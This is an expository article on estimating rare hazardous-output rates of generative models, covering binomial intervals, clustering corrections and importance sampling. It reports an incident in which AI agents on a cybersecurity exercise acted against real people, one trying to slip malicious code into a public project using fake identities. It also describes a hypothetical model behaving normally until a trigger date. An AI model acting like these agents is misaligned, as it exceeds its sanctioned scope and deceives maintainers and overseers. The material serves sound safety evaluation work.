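# Estimating how often a generative model produces rare hazardous outputs when its output density cannot be computed

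## The rate to be estimated and the missing density

A generative model is a program that produces new text, images or other data at random, following patterns it learned from examples. Developers and outside evaluators want to know how often a model produces something hazardous, such as working instructions for a weapon. A carefully trained model rarely does, and the frequency of rare events is hard to measure. Physicists and reliability engineers faced the same difficulty decades ago and developed methods to deal with it. However, several of these methods require the probability of each output the model produces, which many modern generative models cannot provide.

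A generator is any model or system that produces outputs at random, such as an image model, a language model or an agent that uses software tools. Let H be the set of hazardous outputs. The hazard rate, π, is the probability that one random output falls in H. It has a definite value only when the distribution of inputs (which prompts, in what proportions) and the sampling settings are fixed. These settings include the temperature, which controls how random a language model's word choices are.

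Researchers define the rate over different sets of inputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) defines it for each prompt separately, as the probability that a harm judge returns 1 for a random response to that prompt. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* uses the example of a hypothetical AI engineering assistant and defines the rate over a distribution of project descriptions, as the probability that the assistant's suggestion triggers a "catastrophe detector".

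Small values of π matter because of volume. OpenAI (2025) put the traffic of its chatbot ChatGPT at more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At a hazard rate of one in a million, that comes to

2,500,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2,500 hazardous outputs a day.

The traffic figure dates from July 2025, when OpenAI counted over half a billion active users. It is probably low now, since CTV News has reported more than a billion across the company's products. The multiplication is also valid only if the one-in-a-million rate holds for the messages people actually send, and a rate measured on a test set may differ from the rate on those messages.

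An ordinary safety test would almost always miss a rate like this, because a sample of 10,000 outputs would contain no hazard about 99 times in 100. Alignment Research Center points out that a system typically spends longer in deployment than in training, so a constant failure probability can be low enough to go unnoticed in training but high enough to produce a failure eventually.

### A set of outputs and a single output

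The density of an output x, written p(x), is the probability that the generator assigns to exactly that output. (For images and other continuous data it is a probability per unit of volume.) A density is tractable if someone can compute it in practice. The hazard rate is the sum of the densities of everything in H:

π = Σ p(x), over all x in H.

The density of a single harmful answer and the rate of harmful answers can differ by dozens of orders of magnitude. Suppose a language model gave each token (a word or word fragment) in a 200-token harmful answer a probability of one half. The density of that answer is 0.5 to the power 200, or about 10⁻⁶⁰, so the same text will practically never appear twice. The rate of harmful answers could still be one in a thousand, because H contains an immense number of other wordings.

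Counting estimates π without computing p. An evaluator draws n outputs, labels each one, and divides the number of hazardous ones by n. This estimate is right on average for any generator, provided the labels are right, but it takes many samples when π is small. Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, give its relative error as roughly 1/√(nπ). A relative error of about 10 percent therefore requires n to be around 100/π, which is a hundred million labelled outputs for a rate of one in a million.

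An evaluator can avoid waiting for rare failures by sampling from a substitute that fails often and weighting each hazardous output by the ratio of its density under the generator to its density under the substitute. This ratio, called the importance weight, cannot be computed when the generator's density is intractable.

Knowing every output's density would not be enough to give π. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar problem, estimating the probability P that a model answers a question correctly when N different wordings count as correct. One estimator picks a correct wording at random, computes its density and multiplies by N. The other samples answers from the model and counts the correct ones. Their worst-case variances are (N − 1)P² and P(1 − P) respectively, so counting has the smaller worst-case variance whenever P exceeds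 1/N. Hazardous outputs have so many possible wordings that 1/N is far below any rate of practical interest. The first estimator also needs a list of those wordings, which nobody could make.

### Generators with and without a density

The ordinary language model is the easy case. It writes one token at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually chose gives the density of the whole text x in response to the prompt c:

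p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) × p(x₂ | c, x₁) × p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) × …

*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin, 2026) includes the end-of-text token in the product of token probabilities, so the product also accounts for where the model stopped. The factors have to be the probabilities the sampler used, after any temperature adjustment.

*Learning in Implicit Generative Models* (Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan, 2016) uses a distinction from the statisticians Diggle and Gratton between prescribed models, which come with a formula for the probability of their outputs, and implicit models, which come only with a procedure for producing them. This section concerns implicit models, which include simulators in climate science and population genetics and several kinds of AI system.

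Generative adversarial networks (GANs), an early type of image generator, are the standard example of a model whose output density cannot be computed. A GAN draws a random noise vector z, passes it through a neural network G, and outputs x = G(z). If G were invertible, a textbook formula would convert the density of the noise into the density of the image. But an image has far more dimensions than the noise vector, and G has no inverse. To get the density of x, we would have to find every noise vector that G sends below x in all coordinates, integrate the noise density over that region, and differentiate the result with respect to every coordinate of x. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan point out that the first step fails because nobody can determine the region.

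A variational autoencoder also starts from noise, but its network turns each z into a distribution p(x | z) over outputs. The density of x is the average of p(x | z) over all possible z, an integral with no usable solution. Developers train these models on a lower bound instead. A second network, q(z | x), guesses which noise lay behind a given output, and

log p(x) ≥ average of log p(x | z) under q − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)),

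where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. Zhou and colleagues, who carry this method of Kingma and Welling's from 2013 over to language models, show that the shortfall equals the divergence between the guess q and the true distribution of the hidden variable. For importance weights the bound is of little help. A weight is a ratio of two densities, and one lower bound divided by another bounds nothing.

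Diffusion models, which now generate images and also stand in for expensive weather simulators, begin with pure noise and remove it in many small random steps. The density of a single step is simple, often a normal distribution. The finished image, though, could have arrived by any path of intermediate images, and its density is an integral over all of them. Subedi and colleagues assume that they can simulate the steps but cannot evaluate the resulting densities, and they still estimate the probability of a hot and dry extreme in a climate model at rarities down to 10⁻⁵. (A deterministic version of the denoising process does have a computable density, at considerable cost per image.)

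Many recent language models write a reasoning text z before the answer a. The product rule still gives the density of the two together. The density of the answer alone is a sum over every reasoning text that could have preceded it:

m(a | c) = Σ p(z | c) × p(a | c, z), over all z.

Zhou and colleagues call this sum intractable, and Arzhantsev and colleagues approximate it from a sample of reasoning texts. The approximation should work well when typical reasoning supports the answer, but badly when only unusual reasoning leads to it, as is likely for a rare hazard. An evaluator who can see both the reasoning and the answer may be able to avoid the sum by working with the joint density of z and a, but one who sees only the answer cannot.

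An agent with tools alternates between its own actions and replies from outside, such as search results, the contents of files or messages from other people. The density of a complete run is the product of the agent's probabilities for its actions and the environment's probabilities for its replies, and nobody knows how probable it was that a given website would return a given page. (Those unknown factors cancel when two agents act in the same environment.)

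A model behind a text-only interface may have a tractable density that the provider does not disclose. The customer also samples from the whole product, which can include hidden instructions and output filters, so token probabilities for the bare model would describe a somewhat different generator from the one under test.

### What each level of access permits

The choice of estimator depends on what the evaluator can do with the generator.

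| Access | What the evaluator can do | Estimators it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Samples only | Run the generator and read its outputs | Counting, with corrections for labelling mistakes; density ratios learned from samples of two generators; extrapolation from the scores of ordinary outputs |
| Restart from a partial output | Continue the same unfinished output many times | Splitting, which copies the partial runs that have come closest to the hazard |
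| Control of the random inputs or steps | Choose the noise or the prompts, or nudge the intermediate steps | Reweighting by the known densities of the noise or of each step; splitting along the steps |
| Token probabilities | Multiply them into the density of a text | Reweighting with exact importance weights; extrapolation from the probabilities of particular outputs |
| Weights and activations (the model's internal numbers) | Alter the model, follow gradients, read internal states | Substitute generators made by altering the model; splitting guided by internal states; estimates from a statistical model of the activations |

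The rows do not build on one another. Someone who downloads every weight of a diffusion model still has no practical formula for the density of its usual random sampler. Conversely, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a form of splitting that draws every token from the original model and needs no substitute. It does need a signal for grouping the unfinished texts, which can be an outside score or the model's internal states.

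The value of the last row is still an open question. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, argues that methods that examine a model's internals are more promising than methods that only observe its behaviour. His example is a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, a failure that no sample of present-day inputs would reveal. This is a good reason to want such methods, but not evidence that they work. Alignment Research Center, where Hilton works, conceded in its essay that its own attempts had not yet beaten baselines built on importance sampling.

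### Rare inputs and rare draws

The hazard rate π is the average of q(c), the probability of a hazardous output given the input c, over the distribution of inputs. A rate of one in a million can arise because one input in a million always produces a hazard and the rest never do, or because every input produces one with probability one in a million.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study rare inputs to small language models that always choose the most probable next token. Each input therefore determines the output, and only the input is random. They care about rare inputs because these can become much more common when people change how they use a model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also concerns rare inputs, at probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹.

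Angell and colleagues study rare outputs from fixed prompts. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests, first generating one response to each by always choosing the most probable token, then sampling 10,000 responses to each. The share of requests with at least one response judged harmful rose from 1.6 to 74.0 percent for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.3 to 17.9 percent for Olmo-3-7B. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but looked less safe by 1,000 samples per request.

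An evaluator can expose a rare draw by repeating the same prompt. Repetition doesn't help find a rare input when the model is deterministic, so the evaluator has to vary or search the inputs instead. The difference also matters for misuse, because anyone who finds a prompt that always produces a hazardous output can send it as often as they like.

### Two classifiers with different jobs

The hazard classifier is the program, model or person that decides which outputs belong to H. A language model in this role is usually called a judge. The classifier's decisions partly define what is being measured. For example, the judge that Angell and colleagues used returns scores from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A different cut-off would have given different rates.

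Alignment Research Center describes two ways its catastrophe detector can fail. It may miss a harmful action that a more capable system has made to look harmless, or it may flag a harmless action. When harmful outputs are rare, false alarms can outnumber real detections. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000, independently each time, about 63 percent of safe requests would have at least one response flagged as harmful after 10,000 samples. The 74 percent for Llama-3.1-8B is therefore strong evidence of real hazards only if the judge's false alarm rate is well below one in 10,000.

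A ratio classifier has nothing to do with harm. An evaluator takes samples from two generators, A and B, labels each sample by its origin, and trains a classifier to tell them apart. Let D(x) be the classifier's probability that x came from A. With equal numbers of samples from each side, Bayes' rule gives

density of x under A ÷ density of x under B = D(x) ÷ (1 − D(x)).

A score of 0.9 means that x is nine times as probable under A as under B. Mohamed and Lakshminarayanan use this identity to compare real data with a model's outputs. It requires only samples, so it applies to generators with no tractable density. The identity is exact only for a perfect classifier, so a trained classifier gives an approximation.

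Suppose both generators produce a particular poison recipe equally often. A good hazard classifier flags it, while a good ratio classifier gives it a score of 0.5 because either generator is equally likely to have written it. An error in the hazard classifier puts the wrong outputs into the count, whereas an error in the ratio classifier gives an output the wrong weight.

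## Counting hazardous outputs in a random sample

The number of hazards varies between samples from the same generator, so an estimate made by counting needs an interval around it. Clopper and Pearson published the standard interval in 1934, and it remains valid when the count is very small, as it usually is for rare hazards. We assume for now that the hazard classifier labels every output correctly.

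An evaluator draws N outputs independently and finds h hazardous ones. The probability of that count follows the binomial distribution:

P(h hazards) = [N! ÷ (h! (N − h)!)] × π^h × (1 − π)^(N − h).

The 95 percent Clopper–Pearson interval runs from the rate at which h or more hazards would turn up 2.5 percent of the time to the rate at which h or fewer would turn up equally often. If the evaluator repeated the sampling many times, at least 95 percent of the resulting intervals would contain π. Coverage can exceed 95 percent because counts are whole numbers, which makes the interval somewhat wider than necessary. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as conservative for this reason.

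The more familiar interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, relies on a normal approximation. It fails here because its width is zero when the sample contains no hazards. *Position* (2025), a paper on statistics for language-model tests, advises against this approximation when a test has fewer than a few hundred data points. That threshold is too low for rare hazards, since a sample of 10,000 outputs will often contain none.

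*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) applied the Clopper–Pearson interval to a language model's responses to a single prompt, at 99 percent confidence. At a temperature of 0.7, no responses were harmful, so the lower end of the interval stayed at zero. At a temperature of 1.0, four were harmful, and the interval jumped upwards as they appeared. Because of these jumps, evaluators have reason to fix N in advance, since the guarantee no longer holds if they watch the interval move and stop at a convenient moment.

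### The relative error of a count

Each label is 1 with probability π and 0 otherwise, so its variance is π(1 − π). The average of N independent labels has variance π(1 − π)/N. Taking the square root and dividing by π gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − π)/(Nπ)).

For small π, the relative error is close to 1/√(Nπ), the expression Subedi and colleagues use, where Nπ is the expected number of hazards in the sample. Precision therefore depends almost entirely on how many hazards the evaluator finds. Finding a hundred gives a relative error of 10 percent and finding four gives 50 percent, whether the sample had a thousand outputs or a billion. At a rate of one in a million, finding a hundred takes about 100 million outputs.

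Researchers often check faster methods against a count from a large random sample, so the same arithmetic limits how precise those checks can be. If 10,000 samples from one prompt include ten hazardous outputs, the estimated rate is one in a thousand, with a 95 percent interval from about 0.5 to 1.8 in a thousand. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) criticise some earlier work for using reference values based on so few hits in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They tested their own estimator on artificial events whose probabilities they could establish independently.

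### When the sample contains no hazards

A sample with no hazards has no relative error to compute, but it still gives an upper bound. The probability of seeing no hazards in N independent outputs is (1 − π)^N. The bound is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

(1 − π)^N = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ 3/N,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, traces it to a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. To claim a rate below one in a million, an evaluator needs about 3 million outputs without a single hazard.

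*R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists the exact number of clean trials needed to bound the rate with 95 percent confidence: 29 for a bound of 10 percent, 299 for 1 percent and 2,995 for 0.1 percent. These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95 percent interval leaves only 2.5 percent in the upper tail, which raises the 3 in the rule of three to about 3.7.

Kaur applied the rule to public safety benchmarks. If a model passes all 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, the upper bound on its rate is 0.57 percent. The largest of the eight sets she reviewed has 2,100 questions, and passing all of them lowers the bound to 0.14 percent. A model with a true rate of one in a thousand would pass a test of 520 requests 59 percent of the time.

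She also asks how far a clean result should shift someone's belief between two candidate rates, one half the other. With 520 prompts, a clean result is about 14 times as probable at a rate of 0.5 percent as at 1 percent, which is substantial evidence for the lower rate. It is only 1.3 times as probable at 0.05 percent as at 0.1 percent. For that lower pair of rates, one observed hazard is stronger evidence than a clean result, because it is about 1.5 times as probable at 0.1 percent as at 0.05 percent.

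Kaur concludes from this that clean benchmark results cannot certify safety for very rare harms. With at most 100,000 independent trials, no clean result can favour the lower rate by even a factor of two once the higher rate is below about 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. The mathematics is sound, but the limit of 100,000 is an assumption about cost. Angell and colleagues drew more than 3 million outputs from each of their models, although from only 313 distinct requests.

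### An interval for 122 agent runs

The *Incident Report* from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced AI models, describes a case with enough hazards to count. In July 2026, AISI ran seven models as agents on a cybersecurity challenge. Each agent worked inside a simulated network but could also access the open internet. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it.

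Ten out of 122 is 8.2 percent, and the Clopper–Pearson interval runs from 4.0 to 14.6 percent. AISI also says how many runs involved each of two models, and that all the actions by one of them, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, came from a single run. The other nine runs must therefore belong to Anthropic's Mythos 5, which allows a separate interval for each:

| Agent | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | 95 percent interval |
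|---|---|---|---|
| All seven models | 10 of 122 | 8.2% | 4.0–14.6% |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 20.9% | 10.0–36.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 2.9% | 0.1–14.9% |
| The five other models together | 0 of 44 | 0% | 0–8.0% |

The pooled 8.2 percent is an average weighted by how often AISI ran each model, so it doesn't describe any single model, and more runs of Mythos 5 would probably have raised it. The interval around it covers only random sampling variation under the same test conditions, and those conditions were unusual. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

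The runs were not independent either. One agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An early failure could therefore have made later ones more likely. If it did, even the wide interval for Mythos 5 is too narrow.

AISI examined this exercise closely because its security team had noticed suspicious traffic, so the 8.2 percent is also subject to a selection effect and does not estimate the share of all AISI's agent runs that go wrong. AISI is now auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour.

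### Several outputs from each prompt

Most evaluations create dependence in a more ordinary way, by drawing several outputs from the same prompt. Some prompts produce hazards far more readily than others, so once a prompt has produced a hazardous output, the evaluator learns less by sampling from it again than by sampling from a new prompt.

The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this. If q(c) is the probability of a hazard given prompt c, then ρ is the variance of q(c) across prompts divided by π(1 − π). It is 0 when every prompt has the same probability, and 1 when each prompt either always or never produces a hazard. With k outputs from each prompt and N outputs in all, the variance of the estimated rate becomes

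[π(1 − π)/N] × [1 + (k − 1)ρ].

Survey statisticians call the second bracket the design effect. Dividing N by it gives the effective sample size. Take 100 outputs on each of 100 prompts, with ρ = 0.05:

design effect = 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95, and 10,000/5.95 ≈ 1,700.

Drawing more outputs from the same prompts soon stops helping. As k grows, the effective sample size approaches an upper limit equal to the number of prompts divided by ρ, here 100/0.05 = 2,000. Drawing one output from each of 10,000 randomly chosen prompts would instead give an effective sample size of 10,000.

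The correlation between answers to the same prompt can be much higher than 0.05. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models name individual people, measured a correlation of 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt, so its 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones.

The correlation has to be calculated from the yes-or-no labels, even when the hazard classifier also produces a numerical score. In *The Exceedance Design Effect*, a preprint by an independent researcher, Noonan (2026) scored 11,873 reading-comprehension questions grouped by paragraph. The correlation between scores within a paragraph was close to zero, but the correlation between labels for "above the 90th percentile" was 0.064. The choice of cut-off also matters. In a set of documents, the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations with the cut-off at the median and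 621 with it at the 95th percentile.

In Noonan's documents, the dependence weakened towards the tail, but he warns that this does not always happen. If all hazardous outputs come from a few prompts that always produce one, ρ equals 1 no matter how rare those prompts are.

It is tempting to put the effective sample size straight into the rule of three. Kaur advises against this, because the design effect describes a variance, while the Clopper–Pearson formula needs a whole number of independent trials. She recommends a beta-binomial model, which gives each prompt its own hazard probability drawn from a beta distribution. The choice matters. Suppose the 10,000 outputs above contained no hazards:

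- Treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 3 in 10,000.
- Putting 1,700 into the rule of three gives about 18 in 10,000.
- The beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.05 gives about 8.5 in 10,000.

A sample with no hazardous outputs contains no information about how such outputs cluster, so the evaluator has to take the value of ρ from another source.

Published results often omit what a reader needs for this correction. Kaur's example is Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That gives an interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent for the share of prompts. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not say how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful, so the rate per response, which is closer to what users experience, is unknown.

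The definition of a trial also needs care when people search for failures. Kaur argues that a tester who sends a hundred messages, adapting each one to the previous reply, has run one trial. To run a second, the tester must start again with nothing carried over.

### Comparing two generators

Developers often want to know whether a new model is safer than the old one, and this usually takes more data than bounding a single rate. The standard calculation fixes two error probabilities. A two-sided test at the 5 percent level will wrongly report a difference 5 percent of the time when the rates are equal. A power of 80 percent means that the test will detect a real difference of the stated size four times in five. The number of outputs needed from each generator is then

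n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [π₁(1 − π₁) + π₂(1 − π₂)]/(π₁ − π₂)².

For rates of 1 and 2 in 100,000,

n ≈ 7.85 × (3 × 10⁻⁵)/(10⁻⁵)² ≈ 2,400,000.

The test would find about 24 hazardous outputs from the safer generator and 47 from the other. These counts stay roughly the same whenever both rates are low and one is double the other, so if hazards are ten times rarer, the test requires ten times as many outputs.

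Existing benchmarks can be too small to detect changes in even fairly common harms. Kaur calculates that detecting a fall in the rate of harmful outputs from 1 percent to 0.5 percent takes 4,670 prompts per model. With AdvBench's 520 prompts, the power is about 23 percent, so the test would usually miss a real halving. A developer who found no significant difference would therefore learn very little about whether the new model was safer.

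Clustering raises these numbers when each generator gets its own set of prompts. When both generators get the same prompts, the dependence can instead help the comparison, because a difficult prompt is difficult for both and its effect largely cancels. *Who Gets Named* therefore compared models within each prompt and did not apply a design effect to those comparisons.

### Ten thousand responses to each request

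The experiment by Angell and colleagues shows how much a comparison can depend on the number of samples. For each of their five models, the table gives the share of requests that led to at least one harmful response, under greedy output (always the most probable token) and across 10,000 random responses at a temperature of 1.0:

| Model | Greedy output | 10,000 samples per request |
|---|---|---|
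| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, whose order reversed after 1,000 samples per request, tie on greedy output at about five requests each.

The percentages in the last column estimate the chance of at least one hazard in n responses, averaged over requests, rather than the hazard rate. For a request with hazard probability q, this chance is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With n = 10,000, the column is roughly the share of requests for which q is above about one in 10,000, and a request with q of one in a thousand counts almost as much as one with q of one in two.

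The hazard rate can rank two models in the opposite order from the share of requests that fail at least once over many samples. Suppose model A has a one in a thousand chance of failing each time it answers any request, while model B always fails on 1 percent of requests and never on the rest. Model B's hazard rate is ten times as high, yet after 10,000 samples per request, model A will have failed on nearly every request and model B on only 1 percent. Model A is worse if attackers can retry as often as they like, but model B is worse if each person asks once. An evaluator has to decide which situation matters before choosing the statistic.

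Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful responses to about 82 percent of the requests. By the rule of three, 10,000 harmless responses to a request show only that its hazard probability is probably below 3 in 10,000. Some of these requests could have a hazard probability of one in 100,000, which the experiment would most likely have missed. Estimating probabilities far below that level by counting would take millions of responses per request, so Angell and colleagues used the experiment mainly to motivate and check an estimator that samples from a deliberately unsafe model.

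### What repeated outputs reveal

Evaluators can also learn from a random sample without labelling any hazards. In 2017, Arora and Zhang used duplicates in a sample to estimate how many distinct images a GAN could produce. Their test relies on the birthday paradox. In a group of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, because the group contains 253 pairs.

Suppose a generator produces M different images with equal probability. Any two outputs match with probability 1/M, and a batch of s outputs contains about s²/2 pairs. The chance that the batch has no duplicates is therefore close to e^(−s²/(2M)). If half of all batches contain a duplicate, then

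M ≈ s²/1.39.

For batches of 400 images, this gives M ≈ 115,000. Generated images rarely match pixel for pixel, so Arora and Zhang used software to pick out the most similar pairs and judged by eye whether they were near-duplicates. They found duplicates in batches of a few hundred images from several GANs trained on photographs of faces, which suggested that these models produced far less variety than exists among human faces.

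If all 115,000 possible images were equally likely, the hazard rate would be either zero or at least one in 115,000. About 345,000 samples with no hazardous outputs would then rule out the second possibility at 95 percent confidence.

Real generators favour some outputs over others, which weakens the inference. The probability that two outputs match is the sum of p(x)² over all outputs, so it depends mostly on the most common ones. A GAN that produced one face a tenth of the time would soon repeat it, but the remaining outputs could still be highly varied and include rare hazards. The test is even less useful for long texts from a language model, which almost never repeat word for word.

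## Drawing from a biased distribution and reweighting

Counting takes about 100/π outputs to reach a relative error of 10 percent, and nearly all of those outputs are harmless. Physicists had the same problem in the late 1940s, when they simulated neutrons and gamma rays entering thick radiation shields to estimate the small probability that a particle would get through. They used what is now called importance sampling, altering the simulation so that more particles got through and then giving each success a smaller weight to compensate. Andral (2022), in *An attempt to trace the birth of importance sampling*, found the formula in a paper that Herman Kahn wrote in June 1949. Gerald Goertzel described the same idea that month as "quota sampling", and the name "importance sampling" first appeared in print in 1950.

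Kahn and Mann (1957), in *Monte Carlo*, explain the method with two dice. The probability of throwing a total of three is 1/18. Suppose we load both dice so that a one and a two each come up a third of the time instead of a sixth. A total of three now has probability 2/9, four times as high as before, so we count each success as a quarter of a success. The estimate is still right on average, and its relative error is less than half what it would be with the same number of throws of fair dice.

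In the shielding problem, loading the dice means favouring collisions that send the particle forward, leave it with most of its energy and do not absorb it. Kahn and Mann warn that a simulation altered in this way gives very poor estimates of how often particles bounce back. Similarly, a substitute generator that often produces weapon instructions may reveal little about how often the original model produces malware.

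### The identity and the ideal proposal

Let h(x) be 1 if the output x is hazardous and 0 otherwise, and let q be the proposal, the substitute distribution from which the evaluator draws. Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the hazard rate unchanged:

π = Σ p(x) h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The second sum is an average over outputs drawn from q. The evaluator therefore draws n outputs from the proposal, labels them, and averages the label times the importance weight w(x) = p(x)/q(x):

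estimated π = (1/n) × [w(x₁)h(x₁) + … + w(xₙ)h(xₙ)].

This works only if q(x) is above zero for every hazardous output the generator can produce, a requirement called the support condition. If the proposal can never produce some of those outputs, the average omits their share of π, and the estimate is too low however many samples the evaluator draws.

The best possible proposal produces only hazardous outputs, in the same proportions as the generator does:

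q*(x) = p(x)h(x)/π.

Every weight then equals π, so a single sample gives the exact answer. Kahn and Mann achieve this in their dice example by allowing only a one or a two on the first die and forcing the second die to complete the total. Every throw succeeds, and every weight is 1/18. But the formula for q* contains π, the number the evaluator wants to estimate, and they note that designing such a scheme takes at least as much computation as solving the original problem. In practice, evaluators look for a proposal reasonably close to q*.

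The distance from q* determines the error. The relative variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [(average of w²h under q)/π² − 1],

which grows quickly if a few hazardous outputs have very large weights. Those are the outputs that the proposal produces much less often than the generator does.

A common way to monitor this problem is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be about as informative:

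effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights).

The effective sample size equals the number of samples, n, when all the weights are the same and approaches 1 when one weight dominates. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, gives the example of a software project with ten tasks, each taking a random time. The project lasts about 18 days on average, and Owen estimates how often it takes more than 70. He first quadrupled the average length of every task. The effective sample size of 10,000 simulated projects was only 4.9, and one of them carried 43 percent of the total weight. He then lengthened only the four tasks that determine the finishing date. With 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size was about 7,470 and the estimated probability was 3.2 in 100,000, with a relative error of about 1 percent. Simulating the original project and counting the runs over 70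 days would have needed roughly 1,200 times as many simulations for the same precision.

The difference arises because the average squared weights for the individual tasks multiply. Quadrupling the mean of one exponentially distributed task time gives an average squared weight of 16/7, or about 2.3. The product is about 27 for four tasks and 3,900 for ten. The six extra changes made the weights far more variable but did little to make delays more likely.

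### A proposal that misses one kind of hazard

The support condition guarantees that the estimate is right on average over infinitely many runs. An evaluator usually has only one run, and its estimate can be badly wrong without any sign of error.

Suppose a generator produces two kinds of hazard, A and B, each at a rate of one in a million, so that π is two in a million. The evaluator's proposal produces A half the time but B only once in a billion outputs. In 1,000 outputs from the proposal, about 500 will be A, each with a weight of 2 × 10⁻⁶, and almost certainly none will be B. The estimate will be close to one in a million, half the true rate, with a calculated error of about 3 percent. The effective sample size among the hazardous outputs will be the full 500.

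The proposal meets the support condition, so the average over all possible runs includes the missing half, but that half comes entirely from very rare runs. About one run in a million will include a B, whose weight is 1,000, and will give an absurd estimate of about 1 for the hazard rate. The evaluator will almost certainly never see such a run.

This is why incomplete coverage usually makes a generator look safer than it is. *Splitting for Rare Event Simulation* (Dean and Dupuis, 2007) describes the same weakness in proposals designed with a standard mathematical approximation. Some of these did much worse than ordinary counting, and the instability could stay hidden until researchers had generated massive amounts of data.

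As a precaution, the evaluator can draw some of the samples from the generator itself. Owen calls this a defensive mixture and credits it to Hesterberg. If a tenth of the samples come from the generator, and the evaluator computes every weight against the combined distribution, no weight can exceed 10. For a rare hazard, the variance is then at most about ten times that of counting hazards in the same number of samples from the generator alone. This prevents the worst failures, but the added samples are still unlikely to include the missing hazard. In the example above, 100 samples from the generator would have a one in 10,000 chance of including a B.

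A better precaution is to build the proposal from several parts, one for each known kind of hazard. Owen cites work on electrical grids that allowed for about 5,000 ways of failing, but he notes that this approach covers only failures someone has already thought of.

### Putting the weights on the random inputs

For a language model, token probabilities can supply both densities in the importance weight, and Angell and colleagues use them to weight the outputs of their deliberately unsafe model. A GAN has no such probabilities, but a classifier can be trained to approximate the missing ratio. There is also an exact method that requires no density for x.

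All the randomness in a GAN's output x = G(z) comes from the noise vector z. This vector usually has a standard normal distribution, so its density is a simple formula. The hazard rate is the probability of drawing a z for which G(z) is hazardous. The evaluator can therefore draw z from a different distribution q, run the network as usual, label the image and use the weight

w(z) = p(z)/q(z).

This method works even though nobody can invert G or compute the density of an image, but the evaluator must be able to choose z, which a public interface to an image generator may not allow.

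Structural engineers do the same when they estimate how often a simulated building fails. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (Uribe, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2020) treats the uncertain properties of a structure as standard normal inputs to a numerical model. The weights depend only on those inputs, however complicated the model is.

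A drawback of this method is that the weights on z usually vary more than the weights on x would if they could be computed, and never less. This is because an image's weight is an average of the weights of all the noise vectors that produce it.

#### A one-dimensional example

Suppose z is a single standard normal number and the output is hazardous whenever z exceeds 4.75. The hazard rate is then about 1.02 × 10⁻⁶, and estimating it by counting hazardous outputs would take about 98 million samples for a relative error of 10 percent.

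The evaluator instead draws z from a normal distribution with the same spread but centred at 4.75. About half the outputs are now hazardous. Dividing one normal density by the other gives the weight:

w(z) = exp(4.75²/2 − 4.75z) ≈ exp(11.28 − 4.75z).

A sample exactly at the threshold has a weight of about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, and a sample one unit further out has a weight less than a hundredth of that. The average of w²h under the proposal is 6.6 × 10⁻¹², which is 6.4 times π². The relative variance is therefore about 5.4/n, and

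n ≈ 5.4/0.1² ≈ 540.

So 540 samples are as informative as 98 million.

The example also shows that an evaluator estimating a hazard rate should calculate the effective sample size over only the hazardous samples. About 270 of the 540 samples are hazardous, and their effective sample size is about 85 because those just above the threshold carry most of the weight. Over all 540 samples, it would be only a handful, because a few harmless samples with low values of z have enormous weights. That low figure would be misleading, since the estimate multiplies those weights by zero.

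#### High dimensions and separate regions

The example works so well because the evaluator knows which noise values produce the hazard. In a real GAN, the noise vector can have hundreds of coordinates, and nobody knows in advance which values lead to a hazardous image.

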